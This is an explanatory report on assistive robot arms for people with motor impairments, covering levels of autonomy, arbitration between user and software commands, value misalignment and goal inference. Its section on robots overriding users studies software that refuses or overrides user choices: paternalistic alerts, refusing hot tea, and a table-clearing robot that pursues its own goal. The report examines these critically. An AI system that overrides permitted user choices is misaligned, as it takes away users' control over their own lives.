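# Levels of autonomy in assistive robot teleoperation and value misalignment between users and autonomous agents

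## What are assistive teleoperation and levels of autonomy?

In assistive teleoperation, a person with a motor impairment controls a robot, usually with some help from software that adds its own commands. The robot is typically an arm with a gripper, mounted on a powered wheelchair. The user controls it with an input device they can operate, such as a joystick, a head switch, a sip-and-puff tube or a sensor that detects muscle signals. The robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and moving it does without the user. Levels range from direct teleoperation, in which the user does all the controlling, to full autonomy, in which the robot operates without user input.

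The software optimises an objective that an engineer chose, such as reaching the most likely target by the shortest path, and this objective can differ from what the user wants. The difference is harmless under direct teleoperation because the software doesn't move the robot. It matters once the software shares control, which users have good reason to allow because controlling a robot arm without help is hard work.

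### Seven movements and one joystick

Someone in a wheelchair might use a robot arm to get a cup from the kitchen table. Placing the robot's hand at the cup takes three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. Each of these is a degree of freedom, meaning one independent direction in which a robot or an input device can move. Opening and closing the gripper is the seventh. The joystick that comes with Kinova's JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm, has three degrees of freedom: forward and back, left and right, and twist. Other joysticks have two. With either kind, the user can control fewer than half of the arm's degrees of freedom at once.

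The usual solution is mode switching, in which the joystick controls one group of the arm's degrees of freedom at a time and a button changes the group. The number of modes is the arm's degrees of freedom divided by the joystick's, rounded up. An arm with seven degrees of freedom therefore needs three modes with a three-axis joystick, as on the JACO (translation, wrist and fingers), and four with a two-axis joystick. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) had to teach four modes to ten wheelchair users in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*. To fetch the cup, a user slides the hand forward, switches modes, turns the wrist, switches back to correct the hand's height because it is now a little too high, and switches again to close the fingers.

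Papers on assistive arms tend to quote two figures for the burden of mode switching. The first is that it takes up 17.4% of task time. This figure comes from Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), in which six able-bodied adults used Kinova's MICO arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a coffee jar. They had five minutes of training and up to ten minutes per task. The researchers measured switching time as the time the joystick was still just before and after a mode change. The average switch took between one and about three seconds, depending on the modes involved.

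The 17.4% figure is fairly reliable for the people tested. It varied little between tasks or participants, and switching got no faster over half an hour, even though the average participant changed mode more than a hundred times. But the participants were all beginners with full use of their hands. People can also leave the joystick still while they plan their next movement, so a perfect interface would not eliminate the whole 17.4%.

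In other respects the figure is too low. It leaves out the time lost to detours and the time lost because the hand cannot slide and turn at once. In a second experiment, Herlant and colleagues had fifteen people steer a dot across a computer screen, with one mode for vertical movement and another for horizontal. When each switch came with a delay of a second or more, some people took a longer route to avoid switching. Because the figure is a share of task time, it also leaves out tasks that people give up on. Three people who used a JACO at home every day told the researchers that elementary tasks such as eating needed too many movements, and that they often left such tasks to a caregiver.

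The other figure, that picking up and eating a piece of fruit can take 45 minutes, has much weaker support. It comes from one of the ten participants with mobility impairments in a feeding study by Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*. He had access to a Kinova arm with no autonomous features and estimated that bringing one piece of fruit to his mouth would take him about that long, but nobody timed it. Styler and colleagues attribute the estimate to an expert user of the arm, whereas the original paper describes him as an expert with Tecla, a device for operating a tablet by switch.

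For comparison, the study's own feeding robot, which planned and carried out its own movements, averaged a minute and a half per trial. The researchers had tuned it to succeed on the fruit they served. Even if the man's estimate was five times too high, though, the robot would still have been six times as fast.

Better interfaces eliminate some of the time and mode switching that joystick control requires. *Point and Go* (2025) describes a method that changes the frame of reference in which the joystick moves the robot's hand. In a three-task user study, the method cut completion times by 31% and mode switches by 33%.

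Herlant and colleagues tested a program that, on the same kind of map, automatically switched to whichever mode offered the fastest route to the goal. Thirteen able-bodied participants preferred this to switching by hand, although it saved them no measurable time.

This is about the smallest share of control that software can take, yet it already assumes that the user wants to arrive as soon as possible. The researchers had checked this assumption beforehand and found it mostly right. Left to themselves, people were in the time-optimal mode 93%, 73% and 91% of the time on three different maps.

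### From the joystick to full autonomy

Most of the vocabulary for giving robots more control comes from space robotics. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, gives a short history, which Thomas Sheridan reviewed. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control, in which an operator issues goals and a machine carries them out. They meant it for situations where direct control wasn't feasible, such as those with long signal delays, and they included assistive uses from the start.

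Shared control followed in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where systems inferred the intended task from the operator's inputs and adjusted the motion to fit it. In traded control, the human and machine took turns. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later with ROTEX, a German space robot experiment in which the robot handled fine, sensor-guided movements such as turning a shaft.

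Engineers involved with ROTEX already used "shared control" and "shared autonomy" interchangeably. Later surveys have tried to distinguish the terms. One reserves "shared control" for systems whose user adjusts the level of autonomy manually, and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically. The distinction has not caught on, and Hagenow and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms. This report uses "shared control" for both.

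To fetch the cup in direct teleoperation, the user controls every movement, one mode at a time. In shared control, the user pushes the stick roughly towards the cup while the software adjusts the path so that the gripper meets the cup squarely. Both the user and the software influence the motion throughout.

In traded control, the user and the software take turns controlling the robot. In a study by Styler and colleagues, wheelchair users steered a robot arm with a joystick until its wrist camera recognised a printed tag and a circle appeared on a touchscreen. Touching the circle gave control to the software, which filled a cup with popcorn kernels, grasped it, poured it out, set it down, and then returned control to the user.

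Under supervisory control, the user selects the cup on a screen, and the robot plans and makes the whole movement while the user watches, ready to stop it. A fully autonomous robot might bring the cup without being asked. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) told the people they surveyed that a fully autonomous robot can take commands but can also start a household task when it detects the need for one.

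The order of these five is a convention. The early literature treated shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control, while later scales put shared control a step below it. Labels also vary between studies. In the "full autonomy" mode of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' robot, the user normally began by choosing a piece of food. In its "low autonomy" mode, the user also chose how the fork should approach the food and how and when it should approach the mouth, but the robot still planned and made every movement. Both modes would count as supervisory control in the cup example, so users' liking for "low autonomy" in that study is not evidence about how they would feel about joystick control.

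### The arbitration weight

Shared control needs a rule for combining the user's command with the software's. The name for this rule is arbitration. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write a common version as a weighted average:

a_out = α·a_robot + (1 − α)·a_user

Here a_user is the velocity that the user commands, a_robot is the velocity that the software computes, and a_out is the velocity that the arm executes. The arbitration weight α is the software's share of a_out. At α = 0 the formula reduces to direct teleoperation, and at α = 1 the user's command has no effect.

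Suppose the user pushes the hand straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second, while the software has identified a cup to the left as the goal and computes a motion of 10 centimetres per second to the left. At α = 0.25, the hand moves 7.5 centimetres forward and 2.5 to the left each second, about 18 degrees off the user's direction. The deviation is 45 degrees at α = 0.5 and about 72 at α = 0.75. Many systems raise α as the software's confidence in the goal increases.

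Some shared-control systems blend the user's input with the robot's. Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found 32 that do this. Other systems plan the motion by optimisation, or use virtual walls to keep the arm out of certain places.

Even where the formula applies, α may control only part of the arm's motion. In the arm that Collier and colleagues built, α blends only the direction of the two commands. The joystick sets the speed, except close to the goal, where the arm slows down by itself, and the arm stops if the user lets go. So at α = 1, nominally full autonomy, the user cannot steer the hand but can still stop it.

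User agency is the user's actual power to determine what the robot does, while sense of agency is the user's feeling of causing and controlling its actions. Researchers measure sense of agency with questionnaires and timing tests.

How much control users have can differ from how much they feel they have. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) object that the usual spectrum from teleoperation to autonomy leaves out this feeling. One of their examples is WAFFLE, a feeding robot that takes no commands during the meal. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone, and the robot holds back while the signals indicate chewing or talking. In Gupta and colleagues' analysis of participants' written comments about WAFFLE, 11 of the 15 relevant comments described feeling in control.

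This is slightly less paradoxical than the title suggests. Chewing delays the robot, so these users had some power over it even though they had no button. Only two of the seventeen participants had motor impairments, but the case still shows that counting commands is a poor way to measure either kind of agency.

### Why one scale is too coarse

In an early attempt to break down the scale, Beer, Fisk and Rogers defined ten levels of robot autonomy in 2014 and, as Yang and colleagues summarise it, tied each one to the robot's abilities to sense, plan and act. This helps because the user and the robot can divide these three functions in different ways. In the "low autonomy" feeding mode, the robot senses (it finds the fruit and the face) and acts, while the user makes the main planning choices. When someone drives an arm by joystick while a camera marks the cup on a screen, the robot does only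 part of the sensing. Describing both as "partial autonomy" leaves out most of what a user would want to know.

The ten levels still form a single scale. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to an assumption behind this scale, that the robot must be at 0% involvement if the human operator is at 100%. They reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction. In 178 of the 235 papers that stated or implied a definition of autonomy, it meant the absence of a human operator. Kim and colleagues call this operational autonomy and treat it as one of six forms.

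Intentional autonomy, in their scheme, is how far the robot itself works towards a goal while it runs. They plot these two forms of autonomy on separate axes, which distinguishes cases that a single scale cannot. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones can both have a busy human operator, but the drones are also pursuing a goal, while the teleoperated robot would sit idle without its driver. A robot that wanders at random, with no operator and no goal, is in the opposite corner from the drones. Shared autonomy is the region where human and robot are both purposefully involved, either at the same time or in turns.

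The other three forms are non-deterministic autonomy (how much of the robot's behaviour was not specified in advance), cognitive autonomy (how far the robot reasons and decides) and physical autonomy (how freely it moves and powers itself). Kim and colleagues say they do not know how to measure the non-deterministic kind. But Collier and colleagues were able to use the scheme to classify their own robot arm. They rated it low on operational autonomy, because the user's hand never leaves the joystick, and high on both intentional and non-deterministic autonomy, because the software works out the shortest path to the object as it goes.

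A robot can gain autonomy without the user losing control, but only up to a point. The weights in the arbitration formula add up to one, so at any moment the user loses whatever share of the hand's direction the software gains. The independence that Kim and colleagues argue for concerns involvement, which is a looser notion than the final say. The user and the software can avoid the trade-off by controlling different quantities or acting at different times. The software can choose the direction while the user sets the speed, or the user can decide beforehand how the robot will behave and then leave it alone.

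Yang and colleagues tested something close to that last possibility. They asked 21 young adults at an American university to imagine four household robots and rate, on a five-point scale, the sense of agency each would give them. In their fitted model, a robot that acts by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations scores about 0.9 points below one that the user controls. A robot that a hired professional controls remotely scores 2.0 points below, and a fully autonomous robot scores about 1.9 points below. The professional's robot has no autonomy, yet it scores about the same as the fully autonomous one. A scale of robot autonomy cannot explain this result because it does not record who controls the robot.

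The people who gave these ratings had little experience with real robots and were judging imaginary ones. In its description, the robot that learns from its user also let the user take over with a controller at any time, so the teaching may have contributed less to that robot's ratings than it appears.

One participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a 34-year-old man with quadriplegia who cannot feed himself, wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else, with one exception: "what I do want to control is the speed." No single level of autonomy describes this preference either. The arm that Collier and colleagues built comes fairly close to it at α = 1, where the software steers and the user sets the speed.

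## How can the robot's objective differ from what the user wants?

The man who wanted to control only the robot's speed cared about how his food arrived as well as whether it did. An objective that counts only whether and how soon the fork reaches his mouth omits that preference. Utility functions make it possible to measure how much such an omission matters by giving every possible action a number, with higher numbers for better actions.

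Let U_H be the user's utility function and U_R the one that the robot's software optimises. Value misalignment is a difference between the two. Its cost on any one occasion is what the user loses by it:

cost = U_H(best available action) − U_H(action taken)

Suppose the user wants a cup that stands behind a full glass of water. The software counts only time. The user also dislikes waiting, but would wait 200 seconds to avoid a certain spill, and likes steering the arm enough to wait 30 seconds for the chance. In units of seconds:

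U_R = −time

U_H = −time − 200 × (chance of a spill) + 30 (if the user steers)

| Action | Time | Chance of a spill | U_R | U_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software steers straight past the glass | 10 s | 10% | −10 | −30 |
| Software steers around the glass | 14 s | 1% | −14 | −16 |
| User steers by joystick | 60 s | 5% | −60 | −40 |

The software goes straight past the glass, which scores −30 for the user. The detour would have been best at −16, so the user is worse off by −16 − (−30) = 14, which is as bad as a 14-second delay. For a second user, who values steering at 60 seconds, the joystick scores −10 and becomes the best option. The straight path is 20 worse than the joystick for this user, and even software that had learned to avoid the glass would leave them 6 worse off.

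If the glass is empty, the first user's best action is the straight path, and the user loses nothing. The two functions still differ, but nobody would notice until someone filled the glass. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found a similar pattern in a simulation. A robot advised a simulated person searching a series of sites on whether to take slow but safe protection at each one, and the two could weigh health against time differently. Mismatched weights destroyed the person's trust when threats were common but did little harm to it when threats were rare. But trust is a poor gauge of alignment. When both parties were extremely cautious, trust was low even though their weights matched, because the simulated person judged the advice by its outcome.

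McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found their definitions of value alignment diverse and often shallow. The definition with two utility functions is narrower than some others, but it covers the ways a robot arm's objective can differ from what its user wants.

### Six sources of misalignment

The software may infer the wrong goal. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) points out that if two bottles stand on a table and the user drives the robot's hand straight ahead between them, the movement fits either bottle equally well. Software that settles on the left bottle will then help the user towards it, even if the user wants the one on the right. This uncertainty can last for most of a task. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation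 and Teaming* (2017) reports a task with a fork in which the software could not confidently predict the user's goal 69% of the time.

The user's true goal may also be missing from the goal set, the list of goals the software considers possible. Someone might want to push a napkin aside when the list contains only three cups. More commands won't help, because the software can only use them to choose among the cups. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) uses control theory to study what such assistance is like for the user.

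A robot can have the right goal but pursue it in a way the user doesn't want. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) gives the example of a user who knows that the robot should take more care near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. If the robot treats both as obstacles of a certain size, nothing in its model would make it slow down for the glass. Users can also differ in taste. For example, people argue online about how to load a dishwasher, even though many manufacturers print the optimal method in the manual.

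Some users value doing the task themselves, like the second user in the worked example. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* found that participants tended to prefer direct teleoperation to full autonomy, although teleoperation was worse on every objective measure. Participants also disagreed widely about whether the autonomous robot did what they wanted, so some may have preferred the joystick because they didn't trust the robot, not because they valued steering. Collier and colleagues note that research on assistive robots often optimises task success and mental effort but leaves out the sense of agency. A robot built that way would take over both from users who value steering and from users who don't trust it.

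Someone other than the user may have set the robot's objective. A manufacturer might limit an arm's speed to reduce its own liability, or a care home might set a feeding robot to finish lunch in twenty minutes. Inferring the user's goals more accurately would not fix either problem, because the software is already doing what the manufacturer or care home intended. Tufts University's *HRI Accessibility Lecture and Activity*, a set of teaching slides, advises designers to support disabled users' goals and "not just the goals of clinicians and/or caregivers".

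Finally, what a user wants can change. A user halfway to one cup may notice that it is dirty and decide on another. By then the software has several seconds of evidence that the user wants the first cup, all of it correct when the user gave it, and may keep pulling the hand toward it. Preferences can also drift over months. For example, someone who was glad of full autonomy while ill may want to do more after recovering. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process partly because values change while a system is in use.

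### Clumsy robots and noisy commands

A robot that heads for the right cup, along the right path, and drops it has not misjudged what the user wants. It is incompetent. The cost formula as it stands counts both problems, but it is easy to split:

cost = [U_H(user's best action) − U_H(software's chosen action)] + [U_H(software's chosen action) − U_H(what the arm actually did)]

The first bracket is misalignment and the second is incompetence. Better motors and cameras can reduce incompetence without reducing misalignment. They can even make the outcome worse, because an arm that picks up the wrong cup may do more harm than one that fails to reach it.

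Noisy commands are a separate problem, because the user and the software can agree completely about the goal and still get a bad result. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, by Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, distinguishes the command a person intends from the one the interface measures. The two can differ because of the physical limits of the person and the device. For instance, a user of a sip-and-puff tube might puff too weakly and select the wrong movement. Noise can cause misalignment, however, if the software takes the slip as a sign that the user wants something else. Nikolaidis and colleagues' software guards against this by keeping a probability for each goal, so that one push in the wrong direction does not by itself determine which goal the software infers.

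Even without noise, a user's commands would differ from what the user wants, because people choose commands to suit the system they are operating. Most goal inference assumes that users give the same commands whether or not the software is helping. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption with 24 people who steered a spiked ball around a screen to pop bubbles. Without help, players invented tactics such as moving along diagonals. When the software contributed half of the motion, many headed for a cluster of bubbles and left the details to the software.

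In the second study, members of the public used a robot to pick up a cup while the assistance software pulled it towards the wrong places. They still succeeded by correcting for the pull. For example, a user who wants the cup in the middle might push right because the software is dragging the robot's hand left. If the software treats that push as direct evidence of the user's goal, it will infer that the user wants something on the right.

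People can also be wrong about what their own commands will achieve. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a user who wants to lift an object but steers the robot's hand into an unstable grasp, so the object would fall. A command is therefore evidence of what the user wants, and the strength of that evidence depends on how noisy the input is, how the user expects the robot to respond, and what the user believes about the task.

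### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally models a robot that has to work out what a person wants while helping them. Such models are now called assistance games. In the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, on the assumption that the person is acting optimally.

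Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method for alignment. First, a robot that learned its owner's reward function and adopted it would try to get coffee for itself in the morning. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the owner's reward, so that it tries to get coffee for the owner. Second, and harder to fix, watching the owner make coffee efficiently is a poor way for the robot to learn to make it.

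The game has two players, a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of a state of the world, s, and a parameter, θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how probable each value of θ was before the draw. At each step, both see the state and choose an action, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot. Each then sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state then changes and the next step begins. Because they share the reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn, even though the rules don't require either.

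A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its current beliefs about θ, and the human's depends only on these and θ itself. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent, which is still hard but exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating agents with private information.

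An example with paperclips and staples illustrates one possible solution. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

In one example, θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts out thinking all values equally likely. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.04 in their own output to gain 3.2 in the robot's.

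With a robot arm, a user might similarly start by swinging the hand wide to the left, although a straighter route would be quicker, so that the software can rule out the cup on the right as the target.

Because real people do not compute optimal policies, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solves a small version of the game with a simulated human who is more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions. The human wants one of four recipes and cannot tell the robot which. The pair cooked the right recipe 97% of the time when the human chose actions to inform the robot and the robot interpreted them that way, compared with 46% when the human acted as if the robot already knew the recipe. In a simpler two-recipe version, the robot can infer that a human who waits probably wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

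The advantage shrank to 29% against 24% when the simulated human became much more erratic. This is a concern for assistive arms, whose users may have little control over how consistent their input is. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exponentially faster method that made larger games solvable and does not assume the human is rational.

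The game leaves out some of what makes the real problem difficult. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution might be for the human to transmit θ to the robot, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. The user of a real robot arm can't do this because people can't write down their own θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also hold that misalignment in AI arises entirely because the machine lacks information that the human has. This is true of a misread goal or a careless path, and it can be true of the user's wish to steer, since the reward may depend on which player does what. It fits the other three sources less well. If the user's goal is missing from the list of possible θs, it starts with probability zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it. The model holds θ fixed, so a user's change of mind looks like contradictory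 evidence. And if a care home has set the robot's objective, the user and the robot do not share a reward.

### From the game to the robot arm

In the doctoral thesis *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) argues that all of assistive robotics is a special kind of value alignment problem. A robot and a person are perfectly aligned even if both end up following the robot's preference, so Newman adds the condition that the robot must find out the human's preference and carry it out. On this view, an assistive robot, unlike a white cane, chooses its own actions, but it takes its goal from the user.

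Newman formalises the problem as an assistance game. In one task, a user steers an arm by joystick towards one of three marshmallows. The robot observes the joystick commands but not the user's choice of marshmallow, which is the hidden part of the state. The designer can program only the robot, so Newman treats the human's behaviour as given and solves for the robot's. This makes the problem more manageable, but it removes much of what distinguished the game from its predecessor, in which the human did not teach on purpose and the robot did not interpret the human's actions as teaching.

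Newman's review of more than 200 papers on assistive robots also covers people left out of the two-player game. When someone with a spinal cord injury uses a robot arm to eat with friends at a restaurant, the friends don't set the robot's goal, but the robot still has to avoid hitting them. If the robot serves food to the whole table, everyone's goals count, and the designer has to decide whose come first. A therapy robot raises the same problem when doctor and patient want different things. Defining "the user's utility function" therefore requires first deciding who the user is.

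*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes how a robot's objective can differ from what the user wants even when there is only one user and the robot does exactly as told. People choose instructions based on what they expect the robot to do, and those expectations are often wrong. For example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the person meant the good leaves and didn't think to say so.

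Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has at least one plan that achieves it but not the true goal. This is stricter than the cost formula, which counts a problem only when the robot takes a worse action. Asking the user "are you sure that's all you want?" would not solve the problem, because few people would think to specify that tea should contain water. They can't imagine anyone making it without.

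One remedy starts from a plan that the person suggests, which may be based on a mistake. Suppose the person tells a robot that can't climb ladders to climb one and fetch the good tea leaves from the top shelf. The robot can still work out what the person expected to be true at the end, which is that the tea would be made, the good leaves used, and the ladder left by the cupboard. The true goal must be somewhere in that list, and the robot can ask a few questions to establish that the leaves matter and the ladder doesn't. The method needs a model of what the person believes about the robot, which is a demanding requirement, and the published evaluation measures the method's computational performance.

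A joystick user can misjudge what a robot can do in the same way. Someone who believes the arm can't reach the back of a shelf may steer it towards a cup at the front, even though they prefer one at the back. Software that infers they are steering towards the front cup has interpreted the command correctly, but it hasn't identified the cup they prefer.

### When the robot overrides the user

Sometimes designers intend a robot to act against the user's wishes for the user's own good. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, call this robot-mediated paternalism. It happens when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit the user, and the user either doesn't know the objective or doesn't want it. The problem may be the objective itself, such as getting someone to eat more healthily, or how the robot pursues it, such as sending an alert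 whenever they fail to. Ghosh and colleagues say "robot-mediated" because a robot has no benevolent intentions of its own, and its designers are the ones to hold accountable.

Read literally, the definition also covers honest mistakes, since a robot that guides its user towards the wrong cup is giving well-meant help that the user doesn't want. In the central cases, by contrast, somebody has decided that the user's wishes should not determine what the robot does.

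In one scenario from Ghosh and colleagues, María has had a stroke and lives alone. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that will monitor her health and send him alerts. She doesn't think she needs it. If he imposes it on her, its presence is paternalistic, and so is each alert it sends without her consent. Ghosh and colleagues want María and Matthew to decide together, but don't say what should happen if they can't agree. A robotic wheelchair can interfere more than María's robot, because it can physically override the person who depends on it to move.

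Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care can involve overriding someone, as when a carer steps in to keep a person with dementia safe. *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) also discusses when an assistive robot should refuse a command.

Overriding the user's command is easiest to defend when it prevents a collision, though the reason depends on who would get hurt. If the user's hand slips and the robot arm swings towards their face, stopping it gives the user what they want, even though it contradicts the command. If the arm is about to hit a friend across the table, stopping it isn't paternalistic, because it protects the friend, who never agreed to the risk, rather than the user.

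The hard case is a user who knowingly chooses a risk that falls only on them, such as drinking very hot tea. Ghosh and colleagues warn that people often dismiss disabled people's decisions because they assume disabled people don't know what they need. A designer who programs the robot to refuse to serve hot tea may be dismissing the user's decision in the same way.

Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that overrides its users for a less serious reason, to get a better result on the task. In their table-clearing task, a user might steer towards the left bottle when the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left bottle is too heavy. The joystick only informs the software, which controls all the robot's movements. A robot that maximised task performance would therefore ignore the user. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for each step on which the robot visibly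 pursues a different goal from the user's.

The robot also estimates the user's adaptability, which is the probability that the user will switch to the robot's goal on seeing what it is. If this is 0.8 at each step, only 4% of users will not have switched after two steps, so the robot does better to keep pursuing its own goal. If it is 0.2, 64% will not have switched, the penalties accumulate, and the robot does better to adopt the user's goal.

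In an experiment with 51 people, this robot performed better than one that always followed the user's preference, and users' trust in it remained high. But the robot started with the right answer because the researchers had decided which bottle was better. In someone's kitchen, the user may have a reason for wanting the left bottle that the software can't detect.

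## How does the robot infer a goal and combine its commands with the user's?

A robot arm that shares control has to estimate which goal the user is steering towards and decide how far to act on that estimate. It does both many times a second because each joystick movement is further evidence. The procedure has five steps: list the possible goals, model how a user would steer towards each one, update the probability of each goal, compute a helpful command, and combine it with the user's. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a version of this procedure as the standard pipeline for shared control. Many systems don't use it, though. Hagenow and colleagues counted only 22 of their 195 papers under goal or intent inference.

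### From a push of the joystick to a probability

Suppose two cups stand equally far from the robot's hand, one 45° to the left of straight ahead and the other 45° to the right. The user wants a bottle that is 30° to the right and pushes the joystick in that direction. The camera has recognised the cups but not the bottle.

The goal set contains only the two cups. With no evidence favouring either, the software starts each at a probability of 0.5. The starting probabilities could be unequal if, say, the user took the left cup every morning.

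The software then needs a model of how people steer. The usual one is

p(u|g) ∝ exp(β·Q_g(u))

Here u is the user's command, g is a goal, Q_g(u) scores how well the command serves that goal, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A user who follows this model is called "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose formula for particle energies has the same form. The user is more likely to give a good command than a bad one, and β determines how much more likely. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to give any command whatever the goal, so the commands carry no information about the goal. At a very high β the user almost always gives the best command.

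In the example, let Q be the cosine of the angle between the command and the direction of the goal. Q is 1 for a command straight at the goal, 0 for one at right angles to it and −1 for one directly away. The user's command is 15° off the right cup (Q = 0.97) and 75° off the left cup (Q = 0.26). With β = 2, someone who wants the right cup is exp(2 × 0.71) ≈ 4.1 times as likely to give this command as someone who wants the left one.

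Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal:

P(g|u) ∝ p(u|g)·P(g)

The first command raises the odds on the right cup from 1:1 to 4.1:1, a probability of 0.80. If the user gives a second command like the first, before the robot's hand has moved far enough to change the angles, the odds multiply by 4.1 again to about 17:1, a probability of 0.94. If the user's hand then slips and pushes the joystick 30° to the left, this cancels the evidence from one command. The odds fall back to 4.1:1, and the software still favours the right cup.

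The result depends heavily on β. One command gives the right cup a probability of 0.59 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.99 at β = 10. If an engineer tunes β on able-bodied colleagues and then gives the arm to someone with a tremor, the software will treat a twitch as conclusive evidence of the user's goal. When an arm has several modes, the user can give only the commands that the current mode allows, so the software should compare each command with those rather than with the ideal one.

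The bottle's probability stays at zero because the bottle isn't on the list. A probability of 0.94 for the right cup means only that the commands fit the right cup much better than the left one, and they may fit both poorly.

To infer the user's goal, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, scored the whole path so far, not just the latest command. Their rule compares the cost of reaching a goal by way of the hand's current position with the cost of going there directly from the start. If cost is measured as distance, and the hand has travelled 30 centimetres and has 20 to go to a cup that was 48 centimetres away at the start, the user has made a detour of only 2 centimetres, so that cup is a plausible goal. A cup that would have required a detour of 25 centimetres is probably not the goal.

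Dragan and Srinivasa compared this rule, which has memory, with one that has none and always predicts the object nearest the hand. On recordings of people steering an arm, the rule with memory predicted the right object for much more of the movement. The test put the simpler rule at a disadvantage because the intended object was always the farther of two, but they estimated that the rule with memory would still have done better after correcting for this.

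Its weakness was that it expected users to take short paths. Some participants moved one joint of the arm at a time to break up the problem, and the model will misread them. Learning Q from recordings of people steering should help, although in 2012 this was practical only for problems simpler than moving a whole arm.

### Picking one goal and blending

Dragan and Srinivasa's approach, policy blending, computes a movement towards the most probable goal and averages it with the user's command using the arbitration weight α. They argued that much earlier work, including virtual walls and robots that take over near the target, can be written as the same formula with different choices of α.

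In the example, the most likely goal after one command is the right cup, at 45°. Blending this direction with the user's 30° at α = 0.5 moves the hand at 37.5°, halfway between the two. A second command doesn't change this, because the most likely goal and α stay the same.

Dragan and Srinivasa wanted α to rise with the software's confidence. One option is to use the probability itself. Setting α to 0.80 after one command and 0.94 after two would send the hand at 42° and then 44°, so the user would lose most of their influence over the direction within two pushes of the stick. The measure they used in their experiment was distance:

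c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the hand to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D at 50 centimetres, a hand 20 centimetres from a cup gives a confidence of 0.6. This measure is simple, but it gives high confidence whenever the hand passes close to an object, even if the user is only trying to get past it.

The designer must still choose how much α to allow for a given confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa tested two settings with eight students, who controlled a robot arm with body movements tracked by a camera. The "timid" setting increased α gradually and never took full control. The "aggressive" setting took over completely once confidence passed a threshold. Each student tried both settings on easy and hard grasps, and the software predicted correctly on half of the tasks and, by design, wrongly on the other half.

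The aggressive setting took 19.4 seconds longer on average, but the prediction was wrong half the time, and few people would install software that unreliable. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, every student was faster with the aggressive setting. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that it would be more efficient overall if the prediction were wrong in less than 16% of cases. That figure is a rough guide at best, because the study had eight participants and compared two deliberately extreme settings. For other arms too, how far the software should take over depends on how often it is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

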